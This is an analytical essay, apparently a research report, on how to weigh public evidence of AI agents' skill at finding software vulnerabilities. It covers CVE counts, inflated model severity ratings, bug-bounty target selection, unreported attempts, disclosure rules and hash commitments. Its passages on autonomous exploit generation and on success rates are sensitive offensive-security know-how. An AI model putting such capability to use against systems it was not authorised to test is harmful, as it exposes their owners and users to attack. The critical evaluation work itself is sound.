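Garrity also compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. The maintainers therefore rated at least 40 percent of the findings as less serious than Claude did.

Anthropic's later figures support the same conclusion. Of the 95 CVEs on its public list in November, 10 were rated critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low, so 55 percent were critical or high. The maintainers appear to have assigned these ratings.

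Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a supplier can make its product look better by rating flaws low. But according to Garrity, Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude overestimated severity compared with outside reviewers, who have less reason to play flaws down. The way the model produces a rating may be part of the cause. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that models tend to inflate severity when asked directly for a score and do better when they judge each part of the CVSS formula against its definition. A wrong answer on one part can move a flaw from medium to high. Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS answers behind its ratings, so outsiders can't see where the model goes wrong.

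The maintainers of the data transfer tool curl had a worse experience. Mythos Preview produced five findings about curl that were described as confirmed. Curl's security team judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug with no effect on security. The fifth was a vulnerability and got a CVE.

Five findings are a small sample, but if each had an independent 94 percent chance of being a real vulnerability, four or more of the five would fail less than once in 10,000 tries. Counting the ordinary bug as a success still leaves odds of roughly 1 in 560. The 94 percent validity rate is an average over hundreds of projects, and it probably doesn't hold for each of them. People and automated tools have tested curl for years, so a model has few real flaws left to find but plenty of code that only looks suspicious.

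Stenberg did not see this as a reason to dismiss the tools. Earlier AI tools had led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl, and he found that running several models over time kept turning up new problems. Very few of those fixes would appear in a CVE count, because most of the bugs posed no security risk.

### CVEs across the whole catalogue

If AI agents were finding flaws on the scale their makers claim, the CVE catalogue should be growing faster. Whether it is depends on the comparison. The security organisation FIRST forecast in February 2026 that CNAs would publish about 43,757 CVEs that year. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) reported that publication was 46 percent ahead of that forecast by the end of April, and raised the estimate for the year to 65,632. Kjoelen had estimated 55,000 to 60,000 in January. A week after Gamblin's update, looking at roughly the same CVEs,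 he reported that growth was only slightly above the historical trend.

Gamblin also found that almost all of the excess came from two organisations that had greatly increased their output. The same problem arose with the kernel, where one CNA's decisions changed the total.

*Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, from Empirical Security, a company that models security data, avoids this problem by fitting a separate growth curve to the monthly output of each of the 100 largest CNAs and looking for a date when the growth rate changed. Only 24 had sped up measurably in the previous 18 months. The rest had held steady or declined. In the catalogue as a whole, the growth rate last changed in October 2022, before capable AI agents existed.

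The company admits that the method assumes steady exponential growth, works less well for CNAs that publish in quarterly batches, and can't identify the cause of a change. VulnCheck and another CNA, VulnDB, have published CVEs at an accelerating rate ever since they started, so AI is unlikely to be the reason. A CNA with steady output may still have a growing backlog of AI findings.

Suppliers' CVE counts are more suggestive of AI's influence. By May 2026, CVEs from Google's Chrome were up 563 percent on the year before and those from GitHub 476 percent, according to Garrity. GitHub's staff said no single reporter accounted for more than about 3 percent of its volume and no single project more than about 7 percent. A rise spread so widely is hard to attribute to one prolific tool. Garrity thought wider access to good AI models was the most likely explanation, though not every increase could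 be traced to AI.

A CVE count that would have made a company stand out in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026, when many people with a general-purpose model can get similar results.

Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, examined whether AI-found flaws matter to attackers. His company, Securin, compared 186 CVEs publicly attributed to AI with all 40,323 published so far in 2026. Of the AI-found flaws, 29 (15.6 percent) had a public exploit, compared with 1,654 (4.1 percent) of the full set. Four were on Securin's list of flaws that attackers have used, compared with about one expected at the average rate.

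These results are better than sceptics would predict, but they need some caution. Verma says that AI-found flaws were five times as likely to have a public exploit, but the ratio of his own percentages is 3.8. The article also switches between 186 and 185 CVEs. More importantly, the 186 are the flaws that someone chose to attribute to AI, and several are in Windows and NGINX, which attackers watch closely regardless of who finds the flaw. One NGINX flaw had 37 exploits within little more than a week. This proves that the flaw was exploitable and worth exploiting, but not that the AI could have written an exploit, because other people wrote most or all of the 37.

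Securin's AI-found set also has a different mix of flaws from the full set. Memory-handling errors made up 50 or 58 percent of the weaknesses in the AI-found set, depending on which of Securin's two figures is right, compared with 18 or 19 percent in the full set. Injection flaws, including XSS, were only about 4 percent of the AI-found set. By contrast, about three quarters of XBOW's valid reports on HackerOne were for XSS.

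Part of the reason is probably how each kind of flaw becomes public. Reports about live websites seldom lead to CVEs, and AI companies that look for CVEs mostly search open-source code, where memory errors are common and a crash confirms them. So neither record alone shows the full range of flaws that AI systems can find.

### What a CVE establishes, and which ones are stronger evidence

A CVE shows that an organisation authorised to assign CVEs (a CNA) accepted a flaw in a named product as real, and that the flaw is public. That makes it better evidence than a candidate finding or a company's own count of "vulnerabilities discovered". The evidence is strongest when the supplier assigned the CVE, because the supplier knows the software and has a reason not to admit flaws. Some CNAs are research organisations that assign CVEs to flaws they found themselves when no other CNA covers the product,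 so the same organisation both finds the flaw and judges whether it is real.

A CVE count doesn't show how hard each flaw was to find, how many attempts the agent made or how much a person helped. That information has to come from the details of the individual CVEs.

When judging a finder by its CVEs, the most useful detail is how thoroughly others had already searched the target. Anthropic's single CVE in curl is better evidence of skill than most kernel CVEs, because many capable people had already searched curl. AISLE's claim to 13 of OpenSSL's 14 CVEs in 2025 is impressive for the same reason, and because OpenSSL's own team decided what counted as a flaw.

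A flaw's age is also evidence of the finder's skill, but only if other people had been looking for flaws in that code. Many experts missed a 20-year-old bug in a heavily studied encryption library, but one in a driver for forgotten hardware may have survived because nobody read the code. AI tools now find many kernel bugs of the second kind.

Ratings from maintainers or outside reviewers are better evidence than the model's own, given the gap between 91.5 and 51.3 percent. Severity doesn't measure how hard a flaw was to find, but if maintainers rated half the flaws on a list critical or high, the list at least can't consist only of trivial ones.

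The variety of a finder's CVEs matters as well as their number. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM suggests measuring variety in a software project by the share of reported flaws whose type the project has seen before, because an effective security practice should find many different types. The same idea works for a finder. Anthropic's 95 public CVEs cover 19 named types, from forged certificates to SQL injection, which is evidence of range. But 65 of them, about two thirds, belong to three closely related kinds of memory error, and four projects (wolfSSL, LibreOffice, FreeRDP and Wireshark) account for 44 of the 95.

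A working exploit is stronger evidence of hacking capability than a CVE alone. The FreeBSD flaw that VulnCheck traced to Glasswing lets an attacker on the network run code on the machine without logging in. According to Anthropic, the model found and exploited the flaw without human help. If that is right, this CVE is evidence of several parts of hacking capability that the other 39 records in VulnCheck's search do not show.

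A CVE count may miss some of the best evidence. When VulnCheck searched in April, Anthropic had also described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security, and a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Neither had a CVE number yet.

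## How much does the choice of targets decide the result?

Bounty hunters choose which programmes to enter, which of the listed systems to test and which kinds of flaw to look for, so their accepted reports come from targets where they expected to succeed. Their ranks and earnings depend on how promising those targets were as well as on how well they hack.

Human hunters choose their targets carefully. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 of them what matters in choosing a programme, and scope (the systems and types of flaw a programme accepts) ranked first, ahead of the expected reward. Of the 24 hunters they interviewed, 15 preferred a large scope, because more systems should contain more bugs, and 12 preferred new programmes. One sometimes looked for programmes that pay nothing, because flaws there are easy to find. The flaws XBOW found may have been easy to find for the same reason, since many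 of its accepted reports went to unpaid programmes (VDPs).

### How XBOW and FireCompass chose

HackerOne's programmes cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets. XBOW's agent could scan thousands of web applications at once, but the company couldn't afford to test everything, so it built a separate system on top of the agent to pick the targets with the best return.

XBOW's system first used language models to read each programme's scope and policy, and staff corrected some of the results by hand. One programme still removed XBOW because the programme's rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Programmes with such a ban are left out of the agent's record, whether their systems are easy or hard to attack.

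The system then expanded the list of domains. A programme may name only a company's main domain even if the company runs dozens of websites under it, including test versions and rarely visited sites. XBOW describes this step only as a bit of "magic".

Next, XBOW scored each site on what an outsider can observe: its appearance, its firewall or other protections, its responses and redirects, its login forms, the number of reachable pages and functions, and the technology behind it. XBOW hasn't published the weights, or even whether a firewall raised or lowered the score. If firewalls lowered the score, the agent spent more of its time on poorly protected sites, and its total would be weak evidence of how well it can attack well-protected ones.

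The system compared sites' text and screenshots to group those that were nearly identical. XBOW also concentrated on certain classes of flaw. It doesn't name them, but the high share of XSS among its valid reports suggests that XSS was one.

These are sensible ways to spend a limited budget, but they mean that the agent's 433 accepted reports came from sites the company had selected as promising. XBOW hasn't published results for a random sample of sites, which would show how much the selection helped.

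FireCompass chose its targets mainly by age. Its pipeline automatically collected systems that programmes had just added and tested them first, because FireCompass expected the fewest duplicate reports on those systems. Its agents also searched for forgotten systems, and several of the serious flaws it lists were web addresses that still pointed to cloud services their owners had shut down.

Even so, 58 of its 150 reports were duplicates, probably in part because many rivals also test new systems first. The share might have been higher if it had not favored new scope.

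### Two equally good agents

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Agents A and B each test 50 websites. Every site started with 20 flaws, and both agents have a 30 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw. A tests new sites, where other hunters have reported only two flaws per site. B tests sites that hunters have worked on for years, where they have reported 18 flaws per site and the owners have repaired 15 of those.

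| | Agent A, new sites | Agent B, long-tested sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original flaws per site | 20 | 20 |
| Reported and repaired | 0 | 15 |
| Reported but not yet repaired | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet reported | 18 | 2 |
| New flaws the agent finds on 50 sites | 270 | 30 |
| Duplicates the agent reports | 30 | 45 |

Agent A finds nine times as many new flaws as agent B, and 10 percent of its reports are duplicates, compared with 60 percent of B's. A would look far better on a leaderboard, although the two agents are equally good.

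A weaker agent can also find more flaws than a better one. If agent C has only a 10 percent chance of finding each flaw but tests the new sites, it finds 90 new flaws, three times as many as B. The example probably overstates B's total, because flaws that have survived years of testing are likely harder to find than average. If B has only a 10 percent chance of finding each of those, its total falls from 30 to 10.

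### Does the yield really fall with age?

The evidence mostly suggests that bounty programmes yield more bugs when they are new, with a steep fall at first and a slow one later. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of launch and then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the weekly number of discoveries after a year is about a fifth of the number in the first week (52^−0.4 ≈ 0.21), and it falls by only another quarter over the second year (2^−0.4 ≈ 0.76). Some programmes differed. Twitter's rate was almost constant, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

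Walshe and Simpson found in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* that the rate stays roughly constant after the initial surge. This can fit a declining rate, because a rate that drops by four fifths in one year and by a quarter in the next would look nearly flat to anyone who started watching late.

Walshe and Simpson found that a new programme could receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, compared with an average of 0.43 across programmes. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 flaws within a week of launching its programme, about as many as the average programme receives in 25 weeks. Walshe and Simpson attribute the early surge to hackers who run automated tests for XSS and SQL injection. XBOW's agent also found mostly XSS, so an agent like it has the most to gain from testing new programmes early.

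Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's internal data, which included private programmes. They found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, other things being equal. This is a large difference, since the median programme received four. They suspected the true effect was larger, because their model left out scope, and adding systems to a programme gives hunters new places to look.

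Reports may fall because hunters have left, so a decline doesn't prove that the remaining flaws are hard to find. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when more new ones opened. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect and argued that the causation could run the other way, since a platform that is producing many reports attracts new programmes. If hunters left out of boredom, an AI agent that doesn't get bored could do well on old programmes.

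Data on individual hunters suggests that they run out of flaws they can find in a programme. Maillart and colleagues found that the frequency of a hunter's kth rewarded find fell as k^−1.85 within a single programme, so tenth finds were about 70 times rarer than first finds. Across all programmes it fell as k^−1.05, so tenth finds were only about 11 times rarer. They multiplied these frequencies by the hunters' cumulative rewards to estimate the expected payoff, which declined with each further find in one programme (as k^−0.45) but rose slowly across many (as k^0.19). Their explanation is that each hunter has a particular set of skills and soon uses up the flaws in a programme that those skills can reach, so it pays to move to another programme.

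The data is from 2016 and covers people, but an agent's skills are also limited, and an agent can switch to a new site much faster than a person can. A company that runs an agent on thousands of sites can build up a high total from the first few bugs on each, without showing that the agent can find a tenth bug on any one site.

### Neglected and heavily reviewed code

Similarly, an agent that searches neglected projects will collect more CVEs than an equally good agent that searches OpenSSL or curl. The order in which tools search a project also affects how many each one finds, as curl's recent history shows.

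Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reported that his team had worked through 809 possible issues that two AI tools, ZeroPath and one from AISLE, had flagged in curl. About 15 percent, roughly 120, were real problems. He believed that the easy fixes were mostly done and that there was now "a diminishing return". Further AI scans followed, and by May 2026 such tools had probably led to a dozen or more CVEs.

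Mythos Preview scanned the code only after that, and found one vulnerability. In a post collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he saw no evidence that the model was much better than the earlier tools, and that the first tools had found more because they had "many more and easier bugs to find". Mythos Preview was in agent B's position, so the curl results alone don't show whether it was better or worse than its predecessors. Stenberg expected any project that hadn't yet used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws with any modern model.

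However, curl still had more flaws. daniel.haxx.se's *Release presentation* for version 8.21.0, released in June, lists 18 new vulnerabilities, a record for one release. The next version fixed nine more. Stenberg (2026) then announced that the release due on 14 October would fix another 22, including one of high severity, only the third since 2021. The three releases average about nine vulnerabilities a month, whereas curl's bounty programme, according to daniel.haxx.se, confirmed 87 in almost seven years, or about one a month.

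Some of this increase comes from more searching, as curl received security reports in May at twice the 2025 rate. Some may come from new code, because the project merges about ten changes a day. The rest suggests that people had thoroughly searched curl with the old methods but not with the new ones. Other mature projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, had a similar surge in reports (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The age of a codebase is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for a new kind of tool. The number of similar tools that have already searched it matters more.

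AISLE's choice of target makes its record on OpenSSL a little harder to interpret. *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (AISLE, 2026) explains that the company chose the library because it is hard. OpenSSL's maintainers are conservative and short of time, and they have good reason to reject any finding that isn't clear-cut, so this choice made it harder for AISLE to get findings accepted. AISLE (2026) put its total at 20 OpenSSL CVEs in the six months from October 2025.

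But AISLE also started before the surge in AI reports, when few rivals were likely to have used a comparable tool on OpenSSL. A company starting now with an equally good system would have 20 fewer flaws to find there. The best evidence of an advantage over other AI tools would be flaws found after those tools had searched the same code. In its own announcement in September, AISLE (2026) claimed to have done this, with six curl CVEs "after OpenAI and Anthropic found zero". The zero can't cover every scan, because Mythos Preview had found one curl vulnerability in May.

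### Is choosing well a skill?

XBOW and FireCompass could fairly reply that choosing targets is part of hacking. Their human rivals on the leaderboard also chose where to look, for the same reason. Many criminals don't care whose data they steal and look for the easiest victims. A system that can map thousands of sites and rank them by how promising they look may be more useful to these criminals than one that can break into a well-defended bank.

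Criminals also have a wider choice of targets than bounty hunters. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that adversaries "don't have scopes, they just hit the target". Criminals can attack organisations that have never run a bounty programme and whose systems outsiders may never have tested. A bounty record could therefore understate how much an agent would find if someone misused it.

This argument justifies treating a high total as evidence of a real ability, but the ability may not belong to the agent. XBOW's selection system was separate software that relied partly on manual work, and someone else could build one for a weaker agent. Such a system is also useful only when the user can choose among targets. A hospital that pays for a test of its own patient records system has already chosen the target, and so has an intelligence service that wants to get into one particular ministry.

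A bounty total lets us estimate an agent's yield across the kind of sites its operator chose, or roughly how many new flaws it would find if it tested more of them. Its chance of breaking into a given site can be very different. In the invented example, A's 270 new flaws come to 5.4 per site. On one of B's long-tested sites, with two unreported flaws left and a 30 percent chance of finding each, the same agent would have about an even chance of finding anything new (1 − 0.7² = 51 percent). If the two flaws are hard ones that it finds only 10 percent of the time, the chance drops to 19 percent.

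An outsider estimating that second number from a public record would need to know at least which programmes accepted the reports, how old those programmes were and how much testing their systems had already had. Neither XBOW nor FireCompass includes such a list in its account of its run.

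## How many attempts and unpublished reports lie behind the public successes?

Companies seldom publish how many attempts their AI agents made. If a company announces that its agent found 20 serious flaws, the agent may have made 100 attempts or 10,000. An outsider needs that number to estimate how likely the agent is to break into a particular system.

### What counts as an attempt

An attempt can mean a target tried, a run or a report. A target is a website, program or file that the operator pointed the agent at, even if the agent found nothing there. A run is one fresh start of the agent on a target. Language models vary from run to run, so a second run can find what the first one missed. A report is a finding that the operator sent to someone else, usually after discarding doubtful ones.

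The success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reports Claude Opus 4.6 Discovered 22 New Vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026), the model scanned about 6,000 source files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. The 22 vulnerabilities equal about 20 percent of the reports but only 0.4 percent of the files. Anthropic's researchers also say that all 112 reports described real bugs, which would make the success rate per report 100 percent if bugs were counted instead of vulnerabilities.

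Most of the files probably had no vulnerability, so the 0.4 percent isn't a poor result. A count of targets doesn't show whether an agent that found nothing missed a vulnerability or had none to find.

### Twenty findings from 100 runs or from 10,000

The table compares two hypothetical agents that have each found 20 flaws. Each run costs $20, roughly what Anthropic paid per run in one of the searches described below. The chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per run.

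| | 20 findings from 100 runs | 20 findings from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per run | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per finding | $100 | $10,000 |
| Chance of success in 10 runs on one chosen target | 89% | 2% |
| Runs needed for an even chance on that target | 4 | 347 |
| Cost of those runs | $80 | $6,940 |

The first agent is far more dangerous to any specific target. An attacker who doesn't care which victim they hit could use either agent, as long as each flaw earns more than it costs to find.

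The last three rows apply only if every target is equally hard. Suppose instead that the second agent ran once on each of 10,000 websites, that 20 of them had a flaw it always finds, and that it can't find anything on the others. Its success rate is still 0.2 percent, but running it 347 times on a chosen site wouldn't help, because it either succeeds the first time or never does. Telling these two cases apart requires running the agent many times on the same target and counting every run.

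A low success rate per run is a bigger handicap against a live website, such as a bank's, than against open-source software. An attacker can search a copy of the source code thousands of times without anyone noticing, but each run against a website sends requests that the owner may log and block.

### What XBOW and FireCompass counted

XBOW and FireCompass both published the number of reports they filed, but neither published the number of targets or runs. HackerOne has hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW doesn't say how many its agent tested. Its account is consistent with testing 2,000 sites, which would make its 433 accepted reports about 22 per 100 sites, or with testing 100,000, which would make them about 0.4 per 100.

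The same post says that the agent reported "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" over time, but gives its number of submissions as nearly 1,060. The agent may have reported the others to organisations outside HackerOne, or the phrase may be imprecise.

The only public hint about XBOW's runs is de Moor's remark that engineers step in when a task takes more than 100 attempts. CyberScoop doesn't explain whether an attempt is a whole run or a single request to a website. If it is a whole run, the agent's success rate on those tasks was probably below 3 percent, because an agent with a 3 percent chance of success would fail 100 times in a row only about 5 percent of the time.

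The engineers' adjustments, which de Moor called "AI magic", also complicate any count. If an agent succeeds on its 150th attempt after engineers have changed it, it isn't quite the same agent that failed the first 100. A full record would have to show when people changed the system and whether they did so with that target in mind.

FireCompass filed 150 reports in the second quarter of 2026 and 205 over its whole campaign, which continued into July. It records each report's final outcome, but not how many candidate findings its reviewers rejected before filing or how many sites the agent searched without result. The $15,000 it spent on computing in the quarter would cover at most 1,500 runs at $10 each, or 15,000 at $1 each. With at most 77 genuine flaws in the quarter, the agent found one in about every 20 runs at the higher price, or one in about every 200 at the lower.

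The share of reports that organisations accept is useful to the people who have to read them. It is weaker evidence of the agent's ability, because a company can raise it by having staff throw out more of the doubtful findings before submission. Neither company publishes its failed attempts, but human bounty hunters don't either.

### Heelan's 100 runs

One of the first careful counts came in May 2025, with models that are now well out of date. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw is a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it.

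Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code. He picked them by a rule that an automated system could follow: the code that handles one command, the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives and reads requests. He told the model to look for use-after-free flaws and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Then he ran the same query 100 times.

The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. In 66 it concluded that there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These numbers add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

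Heelan described this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. The numbers are too small to be sure, since two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five. Even so, 100 runs per model is far better evidence than the usual comparison of one try each.

He then made the task harder by including the code for every command, about 12,000 lines. The same model found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100, down from 8 percent. An attacker needs 9 runs for an even chance of finding the flaw at 8 percent, and 69 runs at 1 percent.

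While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. This became CVE-2025-37899, the experiment's only entry in the public catalogue. o3 could find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, as the CVE suggests, but it apparently did so once in 100 runs, for a person who had chosen the code, named the type of flaw and recognised the right report among the wrong ones. Heelan estimated that there were about 50 bad reports for every good one.

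A commenter on Heelan's post was unimpressed because the new flaw closely resembled the one he was testing for. Heelan replied that he found it more useful to think of such models as samplers, like a fuzzer (a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks). He wrote that it doesn't matter if 99 percent of the output is nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify the results.

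Whether he is right depends on who or what checks the reports. If a machine can confirm a flaw, for instance by making the program crash, failed runs waste only computing time. Heelan checked the reports in his experiment himself, and he doubted that he would have read every one carefully enough to notice all the useful ones.

### Anthropic's counts in 2026

The fullest recent figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic, the model's developer, used it to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to have interesting bugs. Each run then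 focused on a different file, starting with the most promising. At the end, another copy of the model discarded bugs that were real but trivial.

About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD, costing less than $20,000 in total, found the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic publicised and several dozen others. The publicised flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. A search of the video software FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

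The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the paper warns that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A buyer who wanted only that flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, which cost up to $20,000. If the search produced 40 findings, the average cost was up to $500 each. A company could truthfully advertise any of these prices, but only the $500 and $20,000 figures include the cost of the failed runs.

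The 1,000 runs don't show how reliably the model finds the OpenBSD flaw. Each run concentrated on a different file, so in most of them the model never looked closely at the one containing the flaw. The design was many targets with few runs each, the opposite of Heelan's. The runs also started with the files most likely to contain flaws, so another 1,000 runs further down the list would probably find less.

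Anthropic also reported how many attempts lay behind its Firefox exploits, which a less careful announcement could have left out. It gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities the company had reported and asked it to write working attacks. To succeed, an attack had to read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 per exploit. One of the two exploits used a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, and ThaiCERT mentions this flaw along with the hundreds of attempts.

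Mythos Preview later produced working exploits 181 times in the same experiment and got partway 29 more times. Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts, so Mythos Preview's success rate could be about 60 percent if there were 300 attempts or 20 percent if there were 900. Either way, it did much better than Opus 4.6. Both models attacked a test version of Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so neither model's success rate applies to a real browser.

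In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Those ten would make a very impressive list, but the success rate was about one in 700 runs, lower than that of the second agent in the invented example. More runs per entry point might have raised the number of takeovers, and most entry points may have had no flaw that allows one.

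| Search | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, known kernel flaw, 3,300 lines | 100 runs | 8 | 8% |
| o3, same flaw, 12,000 lines | 100 runs | 1 | 1% |
| Opus 4.6, vulnerabilities in Firefox | About 6,000 files | 22 | 0.4% |
| Opus 4.6, exploits for Firefox flaws | Several hundred runs | 2 | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | Several dozen | A few percent |
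| Mythos Preview, full control of a program | About 7,000 runs | 10 | 0.14% |

The rates in the table aren't comparable because the tasks differ so much, but they show that a few percent or less is an ordinary success rate, even for searches their authors were proud of. When a company publishes a list of flaws without the number of attempts, a rate in this range is a more sensible guess than 20 percent.

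These are also the developers' own counts, and outsiders can't audit them. Anthropic sells the models it was describing, though the result it published for Opus 4.6, two successes in several hundred attempts, was unflattering.

### Why most bug bounty reports stay private

Outsiders can't make up for the missing counts by reading the reports, because most are secret. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, every report starts non-public, and either side can ask to publish it only after the organisation has closed it.

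By default, a resolved report becomes public within 30 days of a disclosure request if neither side objects. A report closed as informative, duplicate or not applicable becomes public only if both sides agree. Some programmes require the organisation's explicit approval for every report. If the organisation ignores repeated requests for 180 days, the finder may publish the report unless the programme's policy forbids it.

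These defaults favour successes. A finder who asks to publish a resolved report usually only has to wait, but one who wants to publish a rejected report has to persuade the organisation that rejected it. Few finders would want to publish their rejected reports anyway. Public reports will therefore make almost any hacker, human or AI, look more accurate than they are.

The rules also exclude many of XBOW's successes. When XBOW announced its rank, 303 of its reports had been triaged but not resolved. These were still open, so under the current standards nobody could have asked to publish them.

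Private programmes restrict disclosure more than public ones, and HackerOne tells anyone who intends to publish not to join them. According to HackerOne's *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, organisations can switch off disclosure entirely in a private programme. If they allow it, only the other participants can read the report. XBOW's agent worked in both public and private programmes, and the company didn't say how many of its results came from each.

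Organisations may have a practical reason for secrecy besides embarrassment. Ahmed, Lee and Deokar (2023), in *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?*, found that programmes that published more of their past reports later received fewer valid ones. Their explanation is that hackers fixate on the published examples and stop looking for anything new. The effect appeared among experienced hackers but not novices. The study was observational, so the explanation is uncertain, but the researchers advised organisations that want new findings to limit what they publish.

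### How many reports are public?

In one study of 368 public programmes, organisations had published 8,712 of 83,473 resolved reports, or 10.4 percent. The researchers don't name the platform, but they describe it as similar to HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

The share of reports made public seems to be lower for HackerOne as a whole, at about 2 percent. A user called wvdv uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, that is meant to include every report HackerOne has made public, and it has 12,618 reports. In 2025, HackerOne gave its all-time total of valid vulnerabilities as more than 580,000.

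This figure is rough. The dataset has no clear date, and if it is a few years older than HackerOne's total, the true share is higher. The dataset may also include published reports that weren't valid, which would make the true share lower. The 10.4 percent estimate is higher partly because it leaves out private programmes. Together, the estimates suggest that outsiders can read roughly one in 50 to one in 10 of the reports behind a typical hacker's record.

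For XBOW, 2 percent of 433 accepted reports would be about nine, and 10 percent of the 130 resolved ones would be 13. A dozen reports could show that the agent had found some interesting flaws, but they would be far too few to estimate how often it found them, even if XBOW had picked the reports at random.

Companies don't pick their public examples at random. XBOW promised a series of posts about "some of our favorite technical discoveries". FireCompass listed ten kinds of serious finding without naming the organisations, so nobody can look them up. Carlini and colleagues discuss three "particularly interesting" bugs from a collection they say numbers in the thousands. None of this is dishonest, and readers learn more from a good bug than from an average one, but such examples don't show how an agent usually performs.

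### Secrecy can also hide successes

Unpublished results aren't always worse than published ones. In April 2026, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them, and the model's few public CVEs badly understated what it could do. A bounty hunter invited to private programmes may also do their best work where nobody else can see it, and a government with a good hacking agent would probably publish nothing at all.

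Anthropic aims to publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or after the supplier releases a patch, but allows extensions. After a patch, it waits before giving full technical details so that users have time to update. In June, Garrity quoted this wait as 45 days, while a version of Anthropic's policy sets it at 30. When he checked the company's public list that month, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and another 168 were due to reach it within 30 days.

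A company may never publish its failures, and its successes stay secret for months, so early counts are hard to interpret. A short public list may mean that the agent found little, or that its operator reported many findings too recently for them to be public.

### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic uses cryptographic hashes to back up claims about flaws that it can't yet describe. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work out the file from the string or construct a second file with the same string.

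Suppose a company finds a flaw in April, writes it up and publishes only the hash of the document, which reveals nothing about the flaw. In August, after the supplier has fixed the flaw, the company publishes the document. Anyone can then calculate its hash and check whether it matches the one from April. If it does, the company had exactly this document in April.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes with their April post, for flaws and attacks that it mentions but doesn't describe. They acknowledge that until the company publishes a document, its hash proves nothing about the contents, and that the files "could be empty". Fifteen hashes also cover very few of the thousands of serious vulnerabilities claimed.

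Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, each with a hash for one finding. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the hashed document includes the project, the version and location of the faulty code, the time of discovery, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a fingerprint of the test attack. It also includes the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm at the time of hashing, so Anthropic can't quietly lower Claude's ratings after maintainers disagree with them, as maintainers often have. If the firm later changes its rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original.

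A hash doesn't prove when Anthropic found the flaw. The ledger lists a date for each commitment, but Anthropic takes that date from its own records, and it can be earlier than the date on which the company calculated or published the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when they first saw the hash. Anthropic added entries in large batches, so a hash that first appeared in an August batch doesn't prove that the company found the flaw in May.

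Someone could also cheat by publishing hashes of 1,000 guesses and later revealing only the ones that turned out to be true. Anthropic's rules make this hard to do unnoticed, because the company never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the withdrawals. Some withdrawn entries are harmless, because editing a finding's details also produces a new hash and retires the old one.

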